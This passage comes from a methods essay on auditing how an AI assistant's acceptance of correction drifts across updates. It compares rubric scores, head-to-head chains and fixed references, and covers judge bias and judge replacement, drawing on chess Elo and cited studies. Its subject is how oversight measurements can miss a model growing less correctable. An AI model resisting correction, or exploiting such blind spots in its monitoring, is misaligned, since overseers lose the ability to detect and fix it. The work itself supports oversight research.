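Average rubric scores are always transitive because each version has a single number, and numbers can't form a cycle. In the example, every version totals 6, so the scores show no drift. That is right for V4 compared with V1, but it hides a real change in behaviour at each of the three updates. Publishing the average for each criterion would reveal these changes.

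The total of 6 also depends on giving the criteria equal weight. If promptness counts double, the four totals are 7, 8, 9 and 7, and V3 shows the most acceptance. If the absence of conditions counts double, they are 9, 7, 8 and 9, and V1 and V4 tie for the most. Whoever writes the rubric sets these weights before the judge sees any replies. When the judge gives only one overall score, the weighting isn't visible and may change from prompt to prompt. Such changes can shift or blur the averages, but they can't produce a cycle. Rubric scores form a consistent order because numbers can always be ranked, so that order is no evidence that the judge applies the criteria consistently.

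An auditor can also lose this guarantee by converting scores into wins. Suppose the three columns in the table are prompts instead of criteria, and the version with the higher score wins each prompt. V2 then beats V1 on two of the three prompts, V3 beats V2, and V1 beats V3. Xu and colleagues left open whether such conversions preserve transitivity, and this example shows that they may not when the auditor adds up wins across prompts. Averaging the paired differences keeps the order consistent, because it counts each two-point loss in full.

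## What happens to each measure over a long series of versions?

Even if a judge's verdicts fit one consistent order, an auditor who adds up many small comparisons can get a misleading total. Suppose the company updates its assistant 50 times and compares each version with the previous one on 200 prompts. Each new version wins 52% of the verdicts, so each accepts correction slightly more readily than the last.

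On the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry model, one step is ln(52/48) = 0.08. When verdicts split almost evenly, the standard error of one comparison is 2/√200 = 0.14. The true change is only a little over half a standard error, so hardly any single update will stand out from chance. The 50 steps together give:

- total drift: 50 × 0.08 = 4.0
- standard error of the total: √50 × 0.14 = 1.0

The total is four standard errors from zero, so the chain shows a drift that no single link could. The total implies that V50 would beat V0 on 98% of prompts. But the size of the drift is still very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2.0 to 6.0, or 350 to 1,040 Elo points.

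Comparing V50 directly with V0 would be more precise and require fewer verdicts. If V50 wins 196 of 200 prompts, the standard error is √(1/196 + 1/4), or about 0.5. That is half the chain's error, using 200 verdicts instead of 10,000.

The paired rubric difference between V0 and V50 is even more precise. If paired differences follow a normal curve, a 52% win rate corresponds to a drift of 0.05 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 1.2, that is 0.06 rubric points per update, or about 3 points after 50 updates. The standard error with 200 prompts is 0.08 points, the same as for two adjacent versions, because the subtraction uses only the scores of V0 and V50. Differences between distant versions may vary more, but doubling the standard deviation would raise the error to only 0.17 points. The change must also fit within the scale, and a series that started at an average of 6.2 would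 reach the top after about 13 updates.

Reusing each version's replies in both of its comparisons makes the chain's error somewhat smaller than 1.0, because the errors from those replies partly cancel, as they do around a loop. If the versions are equal and the judge is consistent on every prompt, the error of a 50-link chain falls to about 0.59. The error still grows with the square root of the number of links.

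### Bias grows faster than noise

Suppose that acceptance of correction never changes, but the judge picks each new version 51% of the time because of something in its style. Each link is wrong by only 0.04, less than a third of its standard error. But fifty links add up to a false drift of 2.0, which predicts that V50 would beat V0 on 88% of prompts.

This bias always points the same way, so it grows in proportion to the number of links, while random errors partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. With these figures, the bias exceeds the standard error of the total at the 13th update and reaches statistical significance at about the 48th. Adding prompts would only make the false drift look more convincing. With 2,000 prompts per link, the standard error of the total would shrink to 0.32, and the false drift would be more than six standard errors from zero.

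Whether a direct comparison of V0 and V50 would expose the error depends on the bias. If every update makes replies a little longer and the judge favors longer replies, V50's replies will be much longer than V0's. A direct comparison and rubric scores could then both show the same false drift. But one update might make replies warmer, the next might add headings, and a third might undo both. Or the newer version might always appear in the position the judge favors. In these cases, the bias can add to the chain's total at each of its 50 links, while a direct comparison includes it about once at most.

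### Chains of game-playing programs

Programmers of chess and Go engines have built long chains of this kind. The chains still went wrong, even though their results depended on who won each game and not on a judge's taste in style.

In a 2019 computer-chess forum thread, *best way to determine elos of a group*, Shawul described a series of neural networks in which each played 200 games against its predecessor. Adding up the rating differences from these matches put a network trained on 40,000 games below the random player at the start of the series. When he matched the two directly, the trained network was at least 100 Elo points stronger. A 200-game match has a standard error of up to 25 points, which grows to about 175 when 50 matches are added together, so chance could explain much of the discrepancy.

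Another thread, *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, gives rough figures for a Go program whose chain of ratings overstated its progress. Version 144 was rated 11,300, and Elf, an outside program that did not change, beat it 85% of the time, which put Elf 300 points ahead. Version 150 was rated 11,530, but Elf still won 80% of games, which put it 240 points ahead. The chain therefore showed a gain of 230 points, while the matches against Elf showed a gain of about 60.

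One likely cause is selection. Leela Zero's developers promoted a new network only if it won about 55% of its games against the current one. A rule like this keeps lucky results and discards unlucky ones, so the results that remain in the chain are too favourable on average. Another programmer pointed out in Shawul's thread that a chain gives an unbiased total only without such a rule. Also, skills that help a network beat a near-copy of itself may be less useful against other opponents.

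In *Stockfish patches*, Blass made a similar complaint about a leading chess program. The gains its developers published for individual changes added up to more than the gain they measured when they tested the whole program.

A company can create the same bias by using one test both to approve an update and to measure its drift. Suppose it releases a candidate only if the candidate wins at least half of 200 verdicts on acceptance of correction, and no candidate actually differs from its predecessor. The candidates that pass will win 52.7% of their verdicts on average. After 50 releases, the chain will show a false gain of about 5.3 log-odds, which is larger than the real drift in the first example. The company can avoid this by collecting fresh replies from each approved version and using only those for the chart.

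### The same budget in different designs

A simple way to compare designs is to treat each one as an electrical circuit. Each version is a junction, and a wire connects each pair of versions that the judge compares. A wire with m verdicts has a resistance of 1/m. Resistances in series add up, while parallel routes lower the total. The *effective resistance* between two versions is the resistance of the single wire that could replace the whole network between them. When win rates are near 50% and verdicts are independent, the variance of the estimated difference in strength is four times this resistance.

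*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) proves that with many comparisons per link, the estimation error scales with the square root of the network's resistance, and that no method can do much better. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives a bound for each pair of items. Its main term depends on the effective resistance between the two items, and a further term depends on how well connected the whole network is.

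Suppose the company has B verdicts to spend over T updates. The resistance between V0 and the last version is then:

- **Chain:** each link gets B/T verdicts and has a resistance of T/B. There are T links in series, so the total is T²/B.
- **V0 as the reference version:** one direct wire with B/T verdicts joins the two, so the total is T/B.
- **Every pair:** each pair gets m = 2B/(T(T + 1)) verdicts. Besides the direct wire, there are T − 1 routes through one other version, each half as good as the direct wire. Together they also give T/B.

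A chain therefore needs T times as many verdicts as either alternative to measure total drift as precisely. The table below gives the standard errors in log-odds for 10,000 verdicts and 50 updates. The last row is a compromise in which every new version is compared with both V0 and its predecessor.

| Design | Verdicts per comparison | Error, V50 against V0 | Error, V50 against V49 |
|---|---|---|---|
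| Chain | 200 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| V0 as reference | 200 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Every pair | about 8 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| V0 and the previous version | 100 each | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Comparing every pair matches the best result in both columns, but the company would have to compare V50 with 50 earlier versions, and it rarely knows at the start how many updates will follow. The compromise is almost as precise and always needs 200 verdicts per update. Every update after the first also completes a loop of three versions, each compared with the other two, so the company can check whether the verdicts are consistent.

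A company that already has a chain of comparisons can remove most of the accumulated error by adding a few direct comparisons between distant versions. Han and colleagues restate Rayleigh's principle that adding a wire never raises the resistance between any two points. How much it lowers the resistance depends on where it goes. If the company uses 200 extra verdicts to repeat one link in the middle of the chain, the standard error of the total falls from 1.0 to 0.995. If it uses them to compare V50 directly with V0, and the two are nearly equal, the error falls to 0.14. The direct link then has 98% of the weight in the estimate of total drift.

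Effective resistance describes only random error. A design with a low resistance can still give a precise estimate of the judge's bias.

### Approving updates one at a time

The choice of baseline also affects how much drift a company can allow without noticing. Suppose it approves any update that lowers the average oversight score by at most 0.1 points from the previous version. Fifty such updates could lower the score by 5 points on a scale that spans only 6. If the company applies the same limit relative to V0, the total loss can't exceed 0.1 points, apart from errors in the tests.

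Drug regulators call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can happen when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines the same risk for diagnostic software that its makers keep updating. In the paper's framework, an update is acceptable if it is no more than a set margin worse on any measure and better on at least one. An update can therefore gain sensitivity and lose a little specificity, much as each update in the earlier trade-off example gained on two criteria and lost on the third.

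One policy compares each candidate with the current version, and another compares it with the first approved version, V0. A fixed baseline suits a model that was already good at the start, but it does not protect later gains. If V20 scores half a point above V0, V21 could lose the whole improvement and still pass.

A fixed baseline also doesn't stop errors from accumulating over repeated tests. If a test wrongly approves 5% of bad updates and a company submits 50 of them, there is a 92% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the tests are independent. In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies that put no limit on errors over the whole sequence. Policies with such a limit controlled bio-creep without blocking many more good updates. The simulations assumed that the patients and the source of the data stayed the same. For a model's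 values, testing against both V0 and the previous version would catch a slow decline as well as a sudden loss of earlier gains.

### When the reference version is too far away

The error of 0.14 for a comparison with V0 holds only while the win rate stays near 50%. The information in one verdict is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a win. This product falls from 0.25 at an even split to 0.018 when V50 wins 98% of the time, which is why the direct comparison in the first example had an error of 0.5.

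Once a reference loses 98% of the time, further drift barely changes the win count. A drift of 0.08 adds four wins in 200 between equal versions, but only about 0.3 of a win against that reference. V49 and V50 would both win about 196 of 200 prompts against V0. Estimating the difference between them from those results would give a standard error of about 0.75, compared with 0.14 if they were judged head-to-head.

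A win rate that stays near 100% therefore doesn't show that drift has stopped. Huang (2026) faced the same ambiguity in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* when measuring how much the framing of a question changes a model's moral verdicts. When a model strongly favours one side of a dilemma, even a large framing effect hardly alters its answers. Huang therefore used separate graded ratings to distinguish models that resist framing from those whose answers are too one-sided to show its effect.

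Rubric scores also saturate, but at the ends of the scale rather than at a certain distance from V0. If V0 averages 3 and V50 averages 5, the rubric can still register a rise to 5.2 in a later version, even if V50 already beats V0 on nearly every prompt.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* is the largest study of which reference to choose. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models on 750 prompts, using each model in turn as the fixed opponent, or anchor. They used five judges and made about 866,000 comparisons. They then checked the ranking produced with each anchor against a ranking based on all pairs of models and against a human leaderboard.

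The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors, and those in the middle generally did best. Depending on the judge, changing from the best anchor to the worst lowered the correlation with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.30. For comparison, the best and worst of the five judges differed by 0.18 when they compared all pairs. The anchor gaps are probably somewhat inflated, since the best and worst of 22 noisy results will differ even if the choice of anchor hardly matters. But saturation explains the pattern well. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so when o3 is the anchor, those prompts don't help rank the others.

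The loss of information means an evaluator needs more prompts. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results against the anchor differ. According to Don-Yehiya and colleagues, detecting this advantage takes 617 such prompts. With o3 as the anchor, both models get the same result on more than half the prompts, which raises the total to 1,372.

This study was about ranking many models through an anchor, whereas a company may only want to know how far its assistant has moved since launch. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a natural baseline where one exists and drawing no conclusions about pairs that don't include it. V0 is the natural baseline for total drift, but it becomes a poor one for recent updates once they all beat it.

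Using a middle version can even improve the estimate of total drift. In the 52% example, V0 and V50 are each 2.0 log-odds from V25, so V0 wins 12% of prompts against it and V50 wins 88%. Comparing both with V25 on 200 prompts estimates the difference between them with a standard error of 0.31, while comparing them directly gives about 0.5. The comparison through V25 takes 400 verdicts instead of 200, but a direct comparison with 400 verdicts would require 200 more prompts and still have a standard error of about 0.38.

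V25 doesn't exist when the series begins, so the reference has to change as new versions appear. Shawul considered this for his networks and called it a target that moves very slowly. In the example, the company could adopt a new reference every ten updates and compare it with the old one on all 200 prompts. Each new reference would win about 69% of the time, well within the informative range. V0 and V50 would then be connected by a chain of five links instead of 50, with a standard error of 0.34, and any bias that each link introduces would enter five times.

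### Keeping the reference fixed

A company can usually keep V0's weights, system prompt and settings. An outside auditor who reaches V0 through an API may find that the provider has withdrawn it or changed what runs under its name. The reversal that Kirgis and colleagues saw in ChatGPT-5 suggests that such changes can happen. Huang counts the model version, the request details and the date of service as part of the system under test. If the supposed V0 drifts in the same direction as the new versions, their win rates against it will understate the change.

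The simplest protection is to store V0's replies when the series starts and give them to the judge every time. The auditor should also store later versions' replies, so that any version can serve as the reference.

If V0's stored replies happened to be unusually accepting, the auditor will compare every later version against them, and the chart will show a drop between V0 and V1 that never goes away, even if the model has not changed. Storing several replies per prompt reduces this error. The auditor also can't add prompts to the old comparison once V0 is gone. Prompts written at V30 can link V30 to later versions, but only the original prompts can link V30 to V0, so the auditor has to keep using both sets for a while.

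### A movement that every model shares

V0 fixes the scale only while the company keeps comparing versions with it, directly or through other stored versions. Suppose the company instead compares each new version only with the current models of three competitors. If willingness to accept correction falls at the same rate in all four models, the win rates don't change and the fitted strengths show no drift. More verdicts among current models won't reveal the drift, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

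Chess federations face this problem constantly, because players improve or decline and current players cannot play those of 1976. In the basic Elo system, the winner of a game gains the points that the loser gives up. A player who joins at 1200, climbs to 1500 and retires therefore takes 300 points out of the pool, and the average rating of the remaining players falls although none of them plays worse. Langholf (2018), in *The self-justifying Elo rating system*, notes that the average rises or falls whenever departing players' ratings differ systematically from the average.

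The rating formula can also move the whole scale. In *An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder Single Round Matches*, Batty (2026) recalculated ratings for programming contests held between 2001 and 2024. A participant's rating fell by an average of 20.9 points per round under Topcoder's original rules but rose by 17.6 under Batty's first Elo-type formula, although the contests and results were the same.

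Batty's final system also raises the starting rating of newcomers by about 51 points a year, on the grounds that they arrive better prepared as the contests get harder. Over 23 years this adds nearly 1,200 points, about doubling the original starting rating of 1200. Batty chose these settings to predict contest results as accurately as possible, and the final system predicts them better than the original. But the predictions depend only on rating differences between people in the same round, so their accuracy can't confirm that a rating of 1500 meant the same ability in 2024 as in 2001.

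Testing that requires a measure that doesn't depend on the opponents. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used the chess engine Rybka 3 to evaluate moves in games from 1976–1979, 1991–1994 and 2006–2009. They selected games in which both players were rated close to the same round figure, such as 2500, and skipped the first eight turns. For each group, they measured how much worse the players' moves were than the engine's choices, in units based on the value of a pawn. They scaled these differences to count less when one side was far ahead.

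| Rating | Average error, 1976–1979 | 1991–1994 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 0.061 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| 2500 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.071 |
| 2400 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.074 |
| 2300 | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.088 |

Players with the same rating played almost equally well in all three periods. Regan and Haworth also fitted a model of how players choose among all available moves, and concluded that there had been little or no inflation and perhaps some deflation. They did not yet have confidence intervals, so small shifts remain possible. *Understanding distributions of chess performances*, a later paper by Regan, Macieja and Haworth, presents further evidence of stability since the 1970s, including the growth in the number of strong players.

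The two measures diverge over longer periods. One project that extended Elo ratings back in time rated the nineteenth-century chess champions Paul Morphy and Wilhelm Steinitz well above 2700, like today's best players. According to the blog post *should these quantities be linear* (2023), engine analysis puts the quality of their moves below 2500. Both results can be right, because the first measures how far they were ahead of their contemporaries and the second measures how well they played by modern standards.

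More recently, chess players may have improved together, which ratings can't show. In September 2020, the free engine Stockfish began to use a neural network, which made it much better for preparation and analysis. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) analysed 3.9 million games played between 2015 and 2023. The median rating hardly changed (1951 before the pandemic and 1928 after it), but the share of draws, which are more common among stronger players, rose from about 24% to 28%. The increase was about as large when the same two players met again with the same colours.

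Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimate that players rated 2000 after the pandemic drew as often as players rated 2144 had before it, and that players rated 1700 drew as often as those rated 1906 had. They could not observe the moves or who used an engine, so players may have become better at reaching draws without improving as much at chess overall. This makes the evidence for a shared improvement less direct than an analysis of the moves would be. Draw rates could not have provided such evidence in Go, where draws are very rare.

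An auditor can look for a similar clue in the share of ties. If every model starts to accept correction outright, the judge should rate more pairs as equal. But ties would also become more common if the models all started to refuse in the same words, so a rising tie rate can suggest that the models have shifted together, but not in which direction.

Average rubric scores would show the direction of a change, because they would rise or fall for all four models. The chess studies also suggest a way to check such a change. Just as Regan and Haworth ran one engine over games from three decades, a company can have one judge score the stored replies of V0, V25 and V50 in a single session, mixed together and without version labels.

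## What happens when the judge is replaced partway through the series?

Anthropic has used Petri, an open-source toolbox in which a judge model scores test conversations for misaligned behaviour, to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A long series like this often outlasts its judge, because judge models are also updated and retired. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) planned to compare two Gemini judges, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study.

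After the judge is replaced, a rubric chart compares V12's score from the new judge with V0's score from the old one, so the scale may have shifted even if the rubric hasn't changed. In a head-to-head comparison, the same judge evaluates both replies, but a chain of comparisons still adds up verdicts from the old and new judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call the general problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity, meaning that if a result changes with the judge, the judge's accuracy alone can't explain why.

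### Three ways a new judge can differ

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, collected 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions, along with human reviewers' ratings of each. They had an older and a newer model from each of three open families score the same texts under the same instructions, so any difference in scores had to come from the judge or from chance. To measure the variation due to chance, they had each judge score the proposals again.

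They describe a judge's score as

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of a text on several criteria (such as soundness and novelty), w is the weight the judge gives each criterion, b is its general leniency, and g converts the total into a number on the scale. An upgrade can change w, b or g.

- **Origin (b).** Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by 0.33 standard deviations on 220 proposals, and by 0.31 on a separate set of 48.
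- **Order (w).** Gemma 4 was on average only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3, within the noise. But it was 0.80 stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest.
- **Resolution (g).** Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Its predecessor had used the scale more widely.

A judge that spread its scores more widely would also mark weak proposals down and strong ones up, so the Gemma pattern alone doesn't prove that the order changed. The rankings are better evidence. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.51 between the two Gemma judges, compared with 0.70 or 0.82 between two runs of the same judge. A straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved.

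Although Mistral 3.2's scores for the proposals had collapsed into a narrower range, the model still responded to their content. It wrote a specific justification for each proposal and, when asked only to list flaws, listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones. Rewording the instructions restored part of the spread in its scores, and the same upgrade caused no collapse on code reviews. The failure was therefore specific to one combination of model, prompt and task, so a judge that has passed a check on coding could still fail when scoring acceptance of correction.

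### The repair for each change

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge scores anything important. Both judges score a small set of examples several times, including some known to be good and some known to be flawed. The auditor then checks for the three changes in this order:

| Change | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Over half the scores are identical, or good and flawed examples differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Do not use the new judge |
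| Order | The judges' rankings agree less than two runs of either judge do | Score the texts again, or keep the old judge |
| Origin | More than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions change | Recalibrate the old scores |

For the company's series, the examples would be stored replies that clearly accept correction, replies that clearly refuse it, and ordinary replies in between.

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing most of their data, then tried them on two new pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek's larger model was more lenient than its smaller one, so newer or larger judges are not reliably stricter. The audit recommended recalibration in both cases. Recalibrating the GPT pair reduced how often the two judges disagreed about whether a proposal passed, from 33% to 19%.

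The order check, if applied strictly, would have called for scoring again after all of these upgrades. In all three open families and in the GPT pair, rankings agreed less between the old and new judges than between repeat runs of one judge. This was true even of the Qwen upgrade, which Zhang and Yang class as mainly a change of origin. An auditor would do better to expect some reordering from any upgrade and treat recalibration as a stopgap.

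### What each change does to a version series

Suppose the company uses one judge up to V6 and another from V7, and the model's behaviour doesn't change between those versions. If the new judge scores every reply 0.3 points lower, the rubric average falls by 0.3, as much as the whole drift from V0 to V12 in the earlier example. A head-to-head comparison of V6 and V7 shows no change, because a constant bias cancels when one judge assesses both replies.

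Rubric scores can have the same protection if the new judge also scores V6's stored replies, which takes 200 extra scores. The paired difference between V6 and V7 then excludes the shift caused by changing judges. Head-to-head judging has an advantage here only because its format requires the new judge to read the older reply as well.

A change in how the judge weighs criteria distorts the results of both methods. Suppose acceptance of correction has two parts, how promptly the model accepts and how few conditions it sets. The old judge weighs them equally, and the new judge counts conditions three times as heavily. V1 accepts more promptly than V0 but sets more conditions, and V2 behaves exactly like V0.

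| Version | Promptness | Few conditions | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| V1 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| V2 | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Either judge, used throughout, would show V2 back at V0's level. But if the new judge takes over at V2, the rubric scores for V0, V1 and V2 are 5.0, 5.5 and 5.5, a false gain of half a point. Chaining head-to-head comparisons also gives a false gain. The old judge picks V1 over V0 and the new judge picks V2 over V1, which puts V2 two steps above V0 even though they are identical. Adding the two steps has no clear meaning because they measure different mixtures of promptness and conditions. Comparing V2 directly with V0 gives the right answer, because the new judge reads both and finds them equal.

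Recalibration can't fix this. It would have to raise V0's 5.0 to 5.5 and lower V1's 5.5 to 5.25, which reverses their order. Zhang and Yang prove more generally, for their model, that if the two sets of weights are not proportional and the texts vary enough, no conversion that consistently preserves or reverses the order of the old scores can reproduce the new ones. Asking for a separate score on each criterion helps because the company then sets the weights itself, but a new judge may still interpret a criterion differently.

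If the new judge loses resolution, meaning that it separates good texts from bad ones less clearly, the rubric chart goes flat. The steady average and narrow interval then look like an absence of drift. When Mistral was upgraded, the gap between its scores for sound and flawed proposals shrank from 0.73 to 0.24 standard deviations, so detecting the same difference would take about nine times as many texts. Zhang and Yang did not test head-to-head verdicts, but Mistral 3.2 could still list flaws, so it might have compared two proposals competently. If a head-to-head judge did lose resolution, its verdicts would turn into ties or near-random picks, and the win rate would move towards 50%, which also looks like an absence of drift.

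### How well verdicts survive a new judge

Ayyagari's study covers one judge upgrade, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, under both methods. The two judges scored the same stored answers from ten models on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average fell from 8.33 to 7.64. On a different set of 500 prompts, the judges compared each model's answers with those of a fixed older model. The two judges' rankings by win rate had a Kendall's tau of 0.78, meaning about 5 of the 45 pairs of models changed order. Two runs of the same Sonnet judge typically differed in the order of about two pairs.

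Replacing the judge shifted the scores a lot but left most of the ranking unchanged. The pairs that switched order were close, which is why they matter for a version series. Both Sonnet judges ranked Claude Opus 4.1 above its successor, Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the successor higher, and Claude Haiku 4.5 split evenly over ten runs. If a company had replaced Gemini with Sonnet between those two versions, the direction of the measured change would have depended on the judge. About 13% of the answers were cut off at a length limit, and some of the disagreement could come from judges treating those answers differently.

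Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found much larger effects with judges from different companies. Five judges compared the same 4,000 pairs of replies from nine models, in both orders, and Han and Kim fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking for each judge. Tau between a judge's ranking and the ranking from human votes ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Luna ordered about 15 of the 36 pairs of models differently from the voters, while the other two each ordered about 2 differently. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain part of its result.

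The judges also favoured different developers. In comparisons with other companies' models, Luna gave Anthropic's models a win rate 24.5 percentage points higher than human voters did, and Haiku gave them one 10.4 points lower. Changing from Haiku to Luna could therefore move the win rate by about 35 points for a company that measures drift against a competitor's model. Much of that preference should cancel if the reference is the company's own V0.

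The wording of the question may have made the judges disagree more. Han and Kim asked which reply better served the user's request, so each judge had to decide how much accuracy, tone and length should count. Judges might agree more often if the question named a value, such as acceptance of correction, but nobody has repeated the test that way.

Replacing the judge can also change biases that had stayed constant. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order of two replies changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 judge and 12% to 15% from MiniMax's judges. Padding a reply with harmless text swayed the small Qwen3 judge about four times as often as it swayed MiniMax's. If the old judge favoured long replies and the new one doesn't, a chain that had been rising with reply length would level off at the replacement, as if the drift had stopped.

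### Telling a changed judge from a changed model

The company can plan for replacing the judge itself, but if it uses the judge through an API, the provider may change it without notice. A fall in the scores could then come from the judge or the product's model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with anchor replies, a stored set of replies with fixed human labels. Updating the product doesn't change these replies, so if their scores move by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

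Li's method watches two streams of scores. One comes from the product's new replies and raises an alarm when quality falls. The other comes from the anchors, which the current judge scores again at regular intervals. The rule for attributing an alarm is:

- If neither stream raises an alarm, report no drift.
- If the anchors raise an alarm before the product stream does, or within a set number of replies after it, blame the judge.
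- If the product stream raises an alarm and the anchors stay quiet for that long, blame the system, meaning the product.

The waiting period matters because a harsher judge lowers both streams, and the product stream may happen to react first.

To decide when the anchors have moved, Li uses a kind of running bet. It starts with a stake of 1. To test whether the judge has become more lenient, each new anchor score multiplies the stake by

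1 + λ(g − g₀)

where g is the judge's current gap from the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, g₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier scores only. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected multiplier is exactly 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five qualities to watch and two directions for each, ten such bets have at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks them.

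Li tested a change of judge on simulated streams of 1,200 rated replies, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash after 300 replies. With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five replies, the method reported judge drift in all 60 runs. The rate is 97% in a separate comparison, apparently because two alarms came before the change. The median detection delay was 498 replies, or about 100 anchor scores. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, the method detected drift in 50 of 60 runs.

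For comparison, Li ran an ordinary z-test at the 5% level after every new anchor score. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because the 5% false-alarm rate holds only for a single planned test. A company that tests its judge once per update has a milder form of this problem, because the chance of at least one false alarm still grows with each update.

The lenient replacement could not show whether the method avoids attributing a judge change to the product, because the product stream responds only to drops in quality. Li therefore also tested the original judge with a stricter prompt. With a waiting period of 300 replies, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The rule can be misleading when there are too few anchors. With 50 anchors and one score for every 20 replies, it detected the Gemini replacement in 4 of 60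 runs. In a simulated shift to a harsher judge, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

If the judge and the product change together, the rule flags only the change in the judge, so real drift in the product can stay hidden until the company has dealt with the judge. The human labels can also become outdated if people change their views on how a model should accept correction.

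A version series makes the check easier, because the company can score all its anchors again at each update. The texts are identical each time, so the model's own randomness doesn't affect the comparison. If the judge were as repeatable as Kaplan's, the company could use 200 stored replies to detect a shift of about 0.07 points in the average, a third of the smallest drift that 200 prompts can detect between versions. For head-to-head judging, the company can store pairs of replies and judge them again. If the win rate between V0's and V5's old replies changes by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

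### Overlap, and judging the archive again

When the company knows that a replacement is coming, it can have both judges score the same stored replies while the old judge is still available, then use the average difference to join the two parts of the chart. This corrects a constant shift in scores, but the estimate depends on the replies chosen. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on Zhang and Yang's 48 test examples and 0.73 stricter on the larger pool. Replies from the series itself, including some with low scores, are therefore safer than specially written examples. Each replacement also adds the error from another estimated difference.

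The simplest remedy works for both methods and doesn't need the old judge. The company keeps every reply and has the new judge assess the whole archive:

1. At each update, store the prompts, the complete replies and the exact instructions to the judge.
2. When the judge changes, run the audit on a sample to make sure that the new one can still tell replies apart.
3. Have the new judge score every stored reply, or repeat every head-to-head comparison, and draw the whole chart from its results.
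4. Keep the old chart and compare the two.

All the points on the new chart then share the same leniency and weights. In the promptness example, the rubric chart becomes 5.5, 5.25, 5.5, and the chain returns to where it started. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, part of Petri's documentation, explains how to score stored conversations with a different judge without running them again. It also recommends looking at differences between runs instead of absolute scores, which is sound as long as the same judge scored both runs.

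The cost is modest. Han and Kim spent about $157 on their judging, or roughly 0.3 cents per verdict. At that price, scoring 200 replies from each of 51 versions would cost about $30, repeating a 50-link chain in both orders about $60, and comparing every pair of versions about $1,500. A more expensive judge or longer conversations would raise all three figures.

Limited evidence suggests that a new judge need not be much worse at assessing old replies. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) simulated a sequence of models, with weak models as the older generation and strong ones as the newer. Judges retrained on the newer replies could replace the older judges with little loss. A new judge may also have seen the material in training, which is a reason to keep the archive private. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of Zhang and Yang's proposals, compared with only 12% for Qwen 3.5.

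If the old and new charts both show a decline, the evidence is stronger than from either chart alone, though two judges can share a mistake. Han and Kim's two best judges each contradicted the human voters on the same one of 23 clear comparisons. If only the new chart shows a decline, the company should read the replies on which the judges disagree most before it reports any drift. It also has to reset any release rule that refers to a score, because the new judge may give an average of 6 to behaviour that the old one rated 6.3.

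## Can head-to-head verdicts be tied to a fixed scale?

Having one judge reassess the whole archive puts every version on the same scale, but when the verdicts are head-to-head, the zero of that scale is still arbitrary. The company can tell that V12 accepts correction less readily than V0, but not whether V12 accepts it readily enough to be released. To learn that from head-to-head verdicts, the company has to compare its versions with something whose level it already knows.

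### Anchors fix the zero and the unit

Suppose people have labelled some replies as level 4 on the oversight rubric and others as level 6. The company can then write the Bradley-Terry model in rubric levels:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(xᵢ − xⱼ)))

Here xᵢ is the position of version i in rubric levels, and s is the change in log-odds per level. Without anchors, adding a constant to every x leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every x while halving s. Fixing one set of replies at level 4 and a second at level 6 removes first the freedom to add a constant and then the freedom to rescale. A version that beats the level-4 replies on 90% of prompts and the level-6 replies on 45% is then at about 5.8. A third set, at level 2, tests whether the steps between levels are equal for this judge.

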